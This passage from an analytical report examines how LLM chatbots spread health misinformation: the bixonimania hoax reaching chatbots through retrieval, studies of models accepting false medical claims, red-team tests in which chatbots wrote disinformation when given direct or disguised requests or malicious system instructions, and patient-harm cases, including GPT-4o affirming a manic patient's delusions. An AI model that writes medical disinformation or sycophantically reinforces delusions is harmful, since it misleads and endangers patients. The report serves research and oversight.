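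The effect was also modest. Even on prompts meant to provoke harmful text, a rise of 4.8% means at most about five more harmful responses in every hundred. The simulated attack showed that a small amount of bad text can get through training and the usual tests, which applies to accidental errors as well as planted ones. It didn't show whether anyone has poisoned a commercial chatbot.

A possible example of an accidental error appeared in August 2023, when people discovered that a mushroom foraging book written with the help of an LLM was wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) describes the errors as likely learned from the model's training data. That is plausible, but LLMs also produce errors that appear in no source, so the book alone doesn't show where its errors came from. Because anyone could buy the book, its false claims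 could reach people who had never used a chatbot.

### Retrieval and the invention of bixonimania

Retrieval generally makes chatbots more accurate, but it also lets a new falsehood reach users within weeks, without retraining. The best-known example is bixonimania, a fictional disease. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it to show how online text ends up in chatbots' answers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the experiment.

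The supposed symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids, and the supposed cause was blue light from screens. The team announced the disease in blog posts on Medium, starting in mid-March 2024. They then posted two bogus papers, on 26 April and 6 May, on a preprint server, where scientists share studies before peer review.

Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The acknowledgements included colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The condition's name alone should have made a doctor suspicious, because "-mania" is a psychiatric term and doesn't belong in the name of an eye complaint.

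In April 2024, chatbots were already describing bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these replies were to questions about bixonimania by name, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

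The disease then got into the scientific literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, dermatologists at a medical institute in India, were among the researchers who cited the bogus preprints, in a study of dark skin around the eyes in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus. The editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editorial staff lost confidence in the work's accuracy and provenance because of three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease". The three dermatologists disagree with the decision.

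The preprint server has since taken down both papers. After news of the hoax broke in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data shapes a model, but judging by the dates, the chatbots probably first retrieved the hoax from the web. Developers collect training text well before they release a model, so a blog post from mid-March could hardly have been in the training data of a chatbot in use in April. Copilot and Gemini could both search the web. By 2025, when ChatGPT might still suggest bixonimania to someone with sore eyes and pink eyelids, the hoax could have reached it through training data or a web search.

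When people described only symptoms, the chatbot had to supply the name bixonimania itself, so those replies are stronger evidence than the replies to people who asked about the disease by name. Chatbots often accept a false premise and elaborate on it, and might have called any invented disease rare and intriguing.

Conditions were almost ideal for the hoax. No honest page mentioned bixonimania, so a chatbot could find only false ones, and few genuine pages had probably linked eyelid colour to blue light. A hoax about chest pain would have to compete with thousands of sound pages. The advice was also fairly harmless, since a person who believed it might do no worse than spend less time at a screen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots answer common questions, but stronger evidence for new or obscure ones, where a seller could fill the gap by inventing both a condition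 and its cure.

The corrected answers don't show that chatbots have become better at recognising fake diseases. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia article, and a chatbot that searches for it will find plenty of pages that describe it as fake. The speed of the correction does fit the comparison with a well, because the answers changed once the pages did, and nobody had to find and persuade each person who might ask.

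The journal article comes closer to De Angelis and colleagues' prediction about scientific journals, although they expected predatory journals and machine-written papers. Here the preprints were a human prank and the journal had peer review. The retraction notice doesn't establish whether an LLM suggested the reference or the dermatologists found it themselves. In either case, the false claim now had a more respectable source, and a later chatbot could have cited the article instead of the preprint.

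A web page can also contain hidden instructions that change what a chatbot does when it retrieves the page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for chatbots that fetch documents, this is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. That seems right, if only because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a new model to be trained.

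### Mistakes in the documents that users paste

Some patients paste in a hospital letter or test report and ask what it means. If the document contains a mistake, the chatbot can either point it out or repeat it. Omar and colleagues, mostly at Mount Sinai, tested which of the two happens in a study that The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release, mentions only nine models and more than a million prompts.)

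*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a test that used claims from three kinds of material. Two physicians inserted a single false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Physicians also selected 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums and validated 300 short invented cases. The researchers asked each model whether the text contained anything medically incorrect, first neutrally and then with ten kinds of bad argument, such as an appeal to popularity.

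Dennstädt gives the rates for the notes and the forum posts in *Medical False Statements*. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* is the source for the appeal to popularity, and Science-Based Medicine is the source for the other figures.

| Material | Wording of the question | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | Neutral | 46.1% |
| Forum posts | Neutral | 8.9% |
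| All | Neutral | 32% |
| All | A senior doctor endorses the claim | 35% |
| All | Ignoring the claim could have grave consequences | 34% |
| All | Many people support the claim | about 12% |

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded that the wording of a claim affects these models' answers more than its truth does. Malkoç calls this effect "clinical language shielding" and cites the study as systematic documentation of it. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% seems to support them, but the notes and the posts contained different claims. The forum myths included the use of rectal garlic, while the false recommendations in the notes included cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus and avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests. Popular myths attract public corrections, and a model may have seen many of those in training, but it can't have seen corrections of recommendations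 that two physicians had just made up.

Two other results suggest that style matters less than Klang believes. Models rarely accepted the false claims in the 300 invented cases, which were also clinical text from physicians. Adding a senior doctor's endorsement to the same claim raised acceptance by only three percentage points. The format of a hospital note may still have a larger effect than an endorsement. To find out, someone would have to test the same false claims with and without that format.

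The models also differed widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google, accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. An average over these 20 models therefore overstates the risk to someone using a large commercial chatbot, especially now that these chatbots use newer models than GPT-4o.

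Omar and colleagues found the low rate for forum posts encouraging because patients usually write informally too, but the letters and test results that patients paste in are not informal. The test also differed from ordinary use because Omar and colleagues asked the models to look for errors, whereas a patient is more likely to ask for an explanation in plain English. Models will probably miss more errors when they aren't asked to look for them.

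Even so, this route adds the least to an infodemic. A mistake in one patient's letter reaches only that patient, who would have read it anyway. The chatbot makes things worse mainly by appearing to provide a second opinion. The greater danger is in hospitals, where a program that summarises records could copy one doctor's error into documents that other staff rely on. The study did not trace errors into such documents and, as the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* points out, it did not examine patients' health or how much users trusted the tools.

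### False articles on request

People can also use LLMs to write false health claims deliberately. The first demonstration to attract much notice came in November 2023. In *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for AI Vigilance*, Menz, Modi and colleagues (2023) used a publicly available OpenAI model to produce 102 blog articles against vaccines and in favour of vaping in 65 minutes. The articles averaged about 170 words, addressed groups such as pregnant women and people with chronic illnesses, and included invented testimonials from patients and doctors. Other AI tools added 20 realistic images in less than two minutes.

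The result was alarming because the researchers had no special skill in getting around safeguards. But Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did not produce such articles in large numbers, so even in 2023 a company could make them harder to generate.

A larger study in the BMJ, *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024), supports that conclusion. In September 2023, the researchers asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT, Bard and HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, wrote 113 of the 120 posts requested. Only two of the 113 were identical. Claude 2 and Copilot refused every request, but Copilot complied when the researchers tried it again 12 weeks later. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the developers, who did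 not respond.

Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, repeated the exercise in November 2025 with six chatbots and six false claims. They made 30 direct requests to each chatbot and 60 disguised ones. The table gives the number of requests that produced disinformation:

| Chatbot | Direct requests (of 30) | Disguised requests (of 60) |
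|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |

Copilot and ChatGPT both used OpenAI's models in both tests, but their results differed. In September 2023 ChatGPT wrote every post requested and Copilot wrote none. By November 2025 the results had reversed. Much of the protection must therefore come from the product that a company builds around a model, and an update can remove it. Tests that use only direct requests can also miss failures, and such a test would have given Gemini a perfect score.

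When two chatbots refuse to write disinformation, people can still get it from others. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, reports that two older models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced nearly all the disinformation researchers requested. Copilot, which did best in that test, refused only 15 of 50 requests. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models and run them on their own machines, where no company can add safeguards later.

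Someone who wants to mislead patients can also set up a chatbot to do it. Researchers gave five models standing instructions to answer health questions falsely, then asked each one ten questions. Four gave polished false answers every time, while Claude refused more than half the time, GDN Online reported. *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities of large language models*, the paper on this study, also found that OpenAI's public store of customised chatbots was vulnerable. Users of such a chatbot would have no way of seeing its instructions.

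These tests measure what chatbots will write, but not how much of it people read. The 102 articles came from an experiment, so they can't be used to estimate how many such articles are online or who sees them. Researchers would have to count published items and their readers to measure an infodemic, as Gallotti and colleagues did for messages about COVID-19. The mushroom book was a real case of machine-written misinformation on sale to the public, but we can't infer from one book how common such cases are.

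### Whether supply was ever the limit

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) examined the fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal, and judged all three overblown. In their view, machine-written falsehoods may not matter much even if they become very common. Felix Simon is also one of the critics of the word "infodemic".

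Their main argument is that false content was never scarce, and that attention and demand limit its effect. In 2020, anyone who wanted to read that vaccines cause autism could already find more pages than they had time for. A woman who reads 20 health posts in an evening will still read about 20 if the number available doubles, and she will choose them according to her interests and whom she trusts. Another 102 anti-vaccine articles will make little difference to her, because she either doesn't want to read them or already has plenty.

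The argument about personalized messages is similar. People ignore most of the messages that reach them, so an article written for young parents has little effect on those who scroll past it. Better forgeries are also of little use to someone whose audience already accepted crude ones. Simon did not want to dismiss every concern, and told the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, that the aim was to bring some "healthy scepticism" into the debate on regulation.

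Experts disagree about how harmful misinformation is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant commented that the extra harm from misinformation "has a ceiling". Another thought that colleagues who considered any group safe from it had not thought through how information reaches people.

The objection is strong against mass-produced articles. The demonstrations of 2023 proved that false articles had become very cheap to produce, but such articles were already abundant, so the lower cost need not change much. Anyone who thinks they will do harm has to show that more people are reading and believing false claims, which can't be done by counting articles.

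However, retrieval weakens the objection, which assumes that a false page has to attract human readers. Few people can have read the bixonimania preprints carefully, and even some of the scientists who cited them apparently did not, yet chatbots passed the claim on to people who had only asked about their eyelids. The supply of false pages may therefore matter after all on subjects with few accurate ones, because a handful of new pages can make up most of what a chatbot finds.

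Private advice avoids the competition for attention more directly. People may well scroll past tailored messages from strangers, but someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her neck wants an answer and will read it. The reply concerns her own lump and does not appear in a feed among unrelated posts.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) provides some evidence that chatbots can change people's beliefs. Conversations with GPT-4o strengthened belief in conspiracy theories when the model was set up to argue for them. A later corrective conversation reversed the effect, and instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced it. However, most chatbots that give wrong health advice are not set up to persuade, and believing a conspiracy theory is very different from deciding what to do about a lump.

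Simon, Altay and Mercier are right that people look for what they want to believe, but this becomes a concern in private conversations with chatbots, where nobody has to have published the claim first. Patients often arrive with a diagnosis already in mind. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* warns that a chatbot may repeat that diagnosis instead of correcting it, because the wording of a question strongly affects the answer. A man convinced that a thyroid problem is making him tired once had to find a website that agreed with him, but a sycophantic chatbot will immediately write him an answer that does so and refers to his own symptoms.

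The reply also counts against those who make it, because if private advice escapes the limits on attention, correct advice does too. Other experiments have found that conversations with chatbots reduce scepticism about vaccines. However effectively chatbots spread claims, they do harm only to the extent that the claims are false and people act on them.

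## Documented cases of patients harmed

People have followed bad health advice from chatbots and come to harm. That is the whole of the fourth premise, and a few published cases are strong enough to support it. But most are weaker than the headlines about them. Where the injury was serious, the conversation is usually missing, or only one side has described it. Doctors published parts of the conversation in two cases, but both patients recovered, and the chatbot may not have made much difference to either.

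### Five questions to ask about a case

A case fully supports the premise only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is the conversation on record?
2. Was the chatbot's answer wrong?
3. Did the person act on it?
4. Would the person have acted differently without it?
5. Is the injury medically established?

A patient's account and a diagnosis may not be enough to show that a chatbot's advice caused harm. Suppose a woman with a swollen calf says a chatbot told her she had strained a muscle, and two days later doctors find a clot in her lung. Without the conversation, nobody can check whether she mentioned her long flight, or whether the chatbot also told her to see a doctor that day. If she would have waited two days anyway, the wrong answer made no difference. The scan that found the clot also can't prove that treatment two days earlier would have prevented any harm.

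The fourth question is about what one patient would have done, so it is narrower than the report's fifth premise, which covers everyone who uses chatbots, including the people chatbots help.

### Bromide in place of salt

In the best-established case of injury, a 60-year-old man went to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he had eaten sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. People once took bromide for insomnia and anxiety, but too much causes bromism, a poisoning that can cause paranoia and hallucinations.

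His doctors worked this out from an odd blood test. His chloride appeared to be 126 mmol/L, well above the normal maximum of 108. They then looked at the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate:

141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The anion gap is normally positive, and a large negative value suggests a measurement error. The chloride reading had mistakenly included bromide. A direct measurement found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre of blood, against a normal maximum of 7.3. The man tried to escape from the hospital, and the doctors had to hold him there against his will. His psychosis faded over three weeks as his blood results returned to normal, and two weeks after discharge he was still well without medication.

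ChatGPT's part in this is much less certain. The man had read about the harms of table salt, noticed that all the advice was about sodium, and decided to try cutting chloride out of his diet. He told the doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. They never saw the conversation and thought the reply was probably about another use, such as cleaning. If so, the statement may have been chemically correct, and the failure was not finding out that he meant to eat the bromide.

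When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5, an older version, what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It also included a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Nobody can tell whether the man received the same answer.

The patient probably would not have taken bromide without the chatbot. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute, and few people would come up with it alone. However, he was already determined to give up chloride, and his diet was so restrictive that he lacked several vitamins, so he might have made himself ill in some other way.

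Retellings have simplified the case. The Times of India's *Doctors warn against relying on AI tools for medical advice* (2025) places the patient in New York and says ChatGPT produced a diet plan that told him to replace all his salt. The case report mentions no diet plan. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* places him in Seattle and says the chatbot suggested the swap. When Live Science first covered the case in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was working to reduce the risks of its services and training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice.

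### Other drugs taken on a chatbot's advice

In Delhi, a 45-year-old man bought a 28-day course of drugs that prevent HIV infection after exposure. He had no prescription and was following advice from an AI chat platform, according to *Delhi man self-administers HIV preventive drugs on AI advice, critical* (De Sarkar, 2026). After seven days he developed Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal reaction that destroys skin and the lining of the mouth and eyes.

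The patient was clearly injured, but the press reports do not reproduce his conversation with the chatbot. Preventive treatment after exposure to HIV is standard medicine, so the chatbot was not necessarily wrong if it mentioned this treatment. The mistake may have been the choice of drugs, since his doctors told LatestLY, an Indian news site, that the ones he took are no longer routinely prescribed. They were also concerned that he could buy them without a prescription. If the pharmacist had refused the sale, the patient would not have been injured, whatever the chatbot had written.

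Another Delhi case is harder to attribute to a chatbot. Uma Kumar, head of rheumatology at the city's AIIMS hospital, described a patient with back pain who bled internally after taking anti-inflammatory painkillers that an AI tool had suggested (The Logical Indian, *AIIMS Doctor Warns Against ChatGPT Self-Diagnosis After Patient Suffers Internal Bleeding*). Many people take these painkillers for back pain without asking anyone, and this patient might well have taken them without the AI tool's suggestion.

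Sam Nelson, an American teenager, died of an overdose in 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI and say ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice about drug use, according to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*. His mother says it gave him false information and ignored the growing risk he faced.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that "these interactions took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT" that is no longer available (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). The company thereby acknowledged that Nelson talked to ChatGPT, but not that the conversations caused his death. The fourth question is especially hard to answer here because people who ask a chatbot about drugs are often already using them. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that the suit also seeks a court order to halt ChatGPT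 Health, which OpenAI launched after Nelson died.

### Treatment refused or abandoned

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often develops slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to start treatment. By their next appointment Riley was convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare change to a far more aggressive cancer, and that the proposed drugs would make it worse. Marzbani found no sign of it in Riley's symptoms, blood tests or scans. Marzbani did not know that Riley had been asking several AI tools about his cancer, according to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

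In the summer of 2025 Riley sent Marzbani a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine, to justify his refusal. Riley's son Ben forwarded it to two researchers whose work it cited. One of them, David Bond, found percentages that looked invented and studies that had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. He could not recognise the summary of his own research. Both researchers urged Riley to listen to his oncologist.

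This is better evidence of a wrong answer than most of the other cases offer. It also weakens the case for checking references as the remedy. Riley had published around 50 scientific papers and often read the studies the tools cited to see whether they matched the tools' answers, but he remained convinced.

Riley agreed to treatment about a year after Marzbani had recommended it. His white blood cell count fell immediately, but he was frail by then and asked for a break after a few infusions. He died in December 2025, and leukaemia was among the official causes. Perplexity said it was "deeply saddened" and remained committed to improving the accuracy of its models.

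Ben Riley, who writes a newsletter about the limits of AI, doubts that his father, Joe, would have accepted treatment in a world without chatbots. In *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026), he wrote "I don't think AI killed my father" and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that Joe would have found other research to support his refusal. Joe had lived for four decades with an illness that doctors never explained, and he was afraid of hospitals. He had also been refusing treatment for most of a year by the time he sent the Perplexity report, so he may have used it to defend a decision he had already made. Still, Richter's transformation is an obscure thing to fear, and Ben believes that his father got the idea from Perplexity. AI probably gave Joe his reason for refusing, and may have prolonged the refusal, without being the only cause of it.

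A 30-year-old woman in Hyderabad had received a kidney transplant after seven years on dialysis. According to Sree Bhushan Raju, a kidney specialist at the hospital, she stopped all her medication on advice from ChatGPT that she no longer needed it because her creatinine was normal. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.) Within weeks her creatinine rose again, and she lost the kidney and returned to dialysis.

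If ChatGPT did write that, the answer was disastrously wrong. Transplant patients need drugs to stop the immune system attacking the new organ, and a normal creatinine level is a sign that the treatment is working. It also seems unlikely that someone who had waited seven years for a kidney would stop the drugs for no reason. However, the evidence that ChatGPT gave this advice is a doctor's account in the Times of India, which does not quote the conversation and at one point describes the drugs she stopped as antibiotics. The same article describes a 62-year-old man with diabetes whose sodium fell dangerously low after he cut out salt, reportedly also on ChatGPT's advice.

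The most complete record of a conversation comes from a case in London. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several recreational drugs. He slept for about five hours over six nights, believed that his brain had been perfected, and talked at length with GPT-4o. He later gave the psychiatrists a transcript, which continues until he was in the emergency department waiting for them to detain him.

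ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but most of its replies encouraged his delusions. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and treated his question as a good sign. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He declined the drug and told staff that a chatbot had influenced him.

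The record shows bad advice, and the patient says he acted on it, but it is hard to identify any resulting harm. He agreed to take olanzapine once he was admitted, so the delay was short. Weeks later, when his care plan restricted chatbots, he refused it again in a private hospital and recovered without it. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT was the only reason he refused the drug. Shah and Morrin consider recreational drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. They also note that he may have asked for supportive replies in a separate chat that they did not see.

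*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis. His symptoms had improved little after six weeks of medication, and he had begun spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. Cause is even harder to separate from symptom in this case. The chatbot may have hindered his recovery, but secrecy and withdrawal are also expected when treatment has not controlled a psychosis.

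### Symptoms explained away

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Winters says he had serious symptoms for six weeks and that ChatGPT attributed them to something else. His lawyers' press release identifies the model as GPT-4o and alleges that it appealed to his faith and coached him to stay away from hospital (Tech Justice Law, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*).

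According to FindLaw, the complaint also quotes ChatGPT as praising his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery", and alleges that one of the doctors who treated him blamed the clot on the resulting immobility. Lying still for long periods is a well-known cause of clots. If the doctor was right, ChatGPT's advice helped cause the embolism as well as delaying its treatment.

All of this is one side's account. The embolism should be easy to prove from hospital records, but lawyers choose which lines of a conversation to quote, and even the doctor's opinion comes from the complaint. A man with serious symptoms for six weeks would plausibly have seen a doctor if nothing had reassured him. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). His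 statement describes how people ought to use the product, and it is compatible with every quotation in the complaint being accurate.

Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old former psychologist from Killarney in Ireland, had a sore throat and then difficulty swallowing. ChatGPT told him that cancer was "highly unlikely", according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, but months later doctors diagnosed stage-four oesophageal cancer. His case became public through an interview with the Daily Mail. Al-Sibai, in *License to Kill*, treats it as another potential death for which ChatGPT would be to blame.

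"Highly unlikely" was probably correct as a statement of probability, since very few 37-year-old men with a sore throat have this cancer. But persistent difficulty swallowing is a recognised warning sign that a doctor should investigate promptly, and in triage even a small chance of a serious illness can justify an examination. The answer was wrong if it left that out, but the published quotations don't show whether it did.

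Accounts also differ on whether Tierney sought medical care before asking ChatGPT. Mathrubhumi reports that he consulted ChatGPT instead of a doctor, and that he partly blamed a "systemic male belief" that he did not need medical attention. MedBound Times' *A Father Trusted AI Over Doctors* says that he had already been to hospital, where staff sent him home with reflux tablets. If so, doctors had reassured him before ChatGPT did. It is also unclear whether the delay worsened his outcome, because cancer of the oesophagus has often spread by the time it affects swallowing. Storyboard18's *When Chatbots replace Doctors* (2025) reports OpenAI's general position that ChatGPT is not designed to provide medical advice or treatment.

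A Swiss case resembles Tierney's but is better documented. A 63-year-old man began to see double a few days after catheter ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who had done the procedure told him this was a harmless after-effect, but to contact a doctor or go to the emergency department if it happened again. When it did, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbances were possible after catheter ablation.

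The chatbot replied that this was possible, that he should inform his doctor, and that the problem usually goes away by itself. Relieved, he stayed at home. When his vision went wrong a third time, about 24 hours later, he called an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that often precedes a stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting damage.

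The title of the case report by Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, overstates the chatbot's role. The man already suspected a stroke and was hoping for a milder explanation that would save him a trip to hospital. His question did not mention stroke. What ChatGPT said in reply was true, but it also left out stroke, the possibility that mattered. He ignored its advice to tell his doctor, just as he had ignored the specialist's instructions. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the symptoms could be a stroke, it advised them not to delay seeking care.

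### The cases compared

The table applies the five questions to the nine cases with the most detail. "Alleged" means that the claim comes from a lawsuit.

| Patient | Conversation on record? | Answer wrong? | Acted on it? | Different without it? | Injury established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who ate bromide, US | No | Unknown, but a similar answer lacked a warning | Yes, by his account | Probably | Yes |
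| Joe Riley, US | In part | Yes, according to a researcher it cited | Yes | Doubtful | Death yes, effect of the delay uncertain |
| Sam Nelson, US | OpenAI accepts that he used ChatGPT | Alleged | Alleged | Unknown | Death yes, ChatGPT's role alleged |
| Scott Winters, US | Quoted in his complaint | Alleged | Alleged | Plausible | Embolism and its cause alleged |
| Warren Tierney, Ireland | Quoted in the press | Probably incomplete | Yes, by his account | Doubtful | Cancer yes, effect of the delay unknown |
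| Man with double vision, Switzerland | In part | Incomplete | Yes, for about a day | Uncertain | Yes, but no lasting damage |
| Man with mania, UK | Yes, at length | Yes | Yes, briefly | Doubtful | Illness yes, ChatGPT's role speculative |
| Kidney patient, India | No | Yes, if her doctor's account is right | Yes, according to her doctor | Probably | Yes, according to her doctors |
| Man who took HIV drugs, India | No | Unclear | Yes, according to press reports | Unclear | Yes |

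No case has a clear yes in every column. The bromide and kidney cases come closest, because the injuries were serious and the patients would probably not have done the same thing without a chatbot. Neither account includes the patient's conversation with the chatbot, but it would be surprising if both were wrong about where the idea came from, and one sound case is enough to support a premise about "some people".

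The fourth question is the hardest to answer. Several of these patients wanted a particular answer before they asked. The Swiss man hoped to avoid the hospital, and Riley already distrusted doctors. This fits Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that people seek out what they are inclined to believe. It doesn't excuse the chatbots' advice, because nurses on telephone lines also hear from people who would rather stay at home, and part of their job is to talk them out of it.

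Omissions may have done as much harm in these cases as falsehoods. The man who ate bromide, Tierney and the Swiss patient each needed a warning or a question about why they were asking, and ChatGPT may have told them nothing false.

### What the incident databases record

Two public collections try to track such events. The AI Incident Database groups news articles and other reports into numbered incidents, which human editors describe. Its entry on Joe Riley, *Incident 1426* (2026), says that he "reportedly" used Perplexity and "allegedly" delayed treatment. The entry is based on a single report, his son's essay, and dates the incident to 5 January 2026, more than two weeks after he died.

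A single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover more than one patient. *Incident 1281* (2025) covers two patients in India, the Hyderabad woman who lost her kidney and the man with low sodium. The bromide poisoning of one man in the United States has its own entry with five reports, more than the two Indian patients have together. The difference reflects press attention rather than severity, since the woman suffered the more lasting injury.

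The database also records a later case as a "variant" of an earlier one, rather than as a separate incident, if the causes, harms and AI system are the same. The number of incidents therefore might not rise even if a hundred more people poisoned themselves with bromide on ChatGPT's advice, though grouping cases this way is sensible for a catalogue of the ways AI can go wrong.

Software then sorts the incidents by type of risk. It filed Riley's under "false or misleading information" and the Hyderabad cases under "lack of capability or robustness", although in each of them a patient reportedly gave up treatment because of a wrong answer. A count of the misinformation category alone would therefore leave out the Hyderabad cases, including the one in which a patient lost a kidney.

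The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more heavily on AI. Its entry on Tierney, *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis*, has an AI-generated summary and an AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The explanation describes the harm as "indirect" but concludes that ChatGPT "directly contributed" to it. It mentions neither the reflux tablets nor the possibility that the cancer had already spread. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, but the entry still turns a newspaper interview into a firm claim about cause and effect without adding new evidence.

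### What cases can and cannot show

A good case report can prove that a kind of harm is possible and show how it happens. The bromide case did this for a danger that few people would have thought to test for, and other doctors now know to ask about it. Patients in the cases here were harmed because they took something dangerous, gave up a treatment they needed, or stayed at home when they should have seen a doctor.

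Documented cases can't show how often chatbots harm patients. The number of known cases depends on both how many people were harmed and the chance that a case becomes public, and nobody knows that chance. Ten known cases would mean about 100 people harmed if one case in ten becomes public, and about 100,000 if one in 10,000 does.

The chance that doctors learn of a chatbot's involvement is probably low. The man with bromism at first told his doctors that he took no medicines or supplements, and he told them about ChatGPT only after his mind had cleared. Marzbani did not know at first that Riley was consulting AI. Shah and Morrin recommend that psychiatrists ask patients about chatbots, which suggests that many do not ask. If a patient dies at home after a chatbot's reassuring answer, nobody else may know about the conversation.

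The cases that do become public are not typical either. Journals publish reports of unusual illnesses, and bromism is now so rare that any new case is interesting. They are much less likely to publish the case of a man who has a heart attack after a chatbot tells him to rest, because every week doctors see patients who came in too late. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent rare poisonings relative to ordinary delays in treatment.

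Some harms involve no injury that a doctor could confirm. *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reports a daughter's claim that ChatGPT misread her mother's cancer records and gave false hope about how long she would live. The daughter says this delayed her goodbye, which, if true, was an important loss for the family.

When many people use a chatbot, alarming stories can also arise without any fault in its advice. As an invented example, suppose that two million people a year ask about a sore throat, that one in 100,000 of them has cancer, and that the chatbot tells them all that cancer is highly unlikely. That would be correct in every case, yet 20 people a year would still have a story much like Tierney's. Judging the chatbot would require knowing whether it told people which symptoms warrant seeing a doctor, and how many of the 20 a doctor would also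 have reassured.

Finally, people don't file incident reports when a chatbot gives good advice. If ChatGPT persuades a man to have his chest pain examined, it may save his life, but he has no reason to sue and a database of harms would not include his case. Even a complete list of injured patients would therefore not be enough to decide whether people are worse off with chatbots than without them.

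## Whether people make worse health decisions with a chatbot

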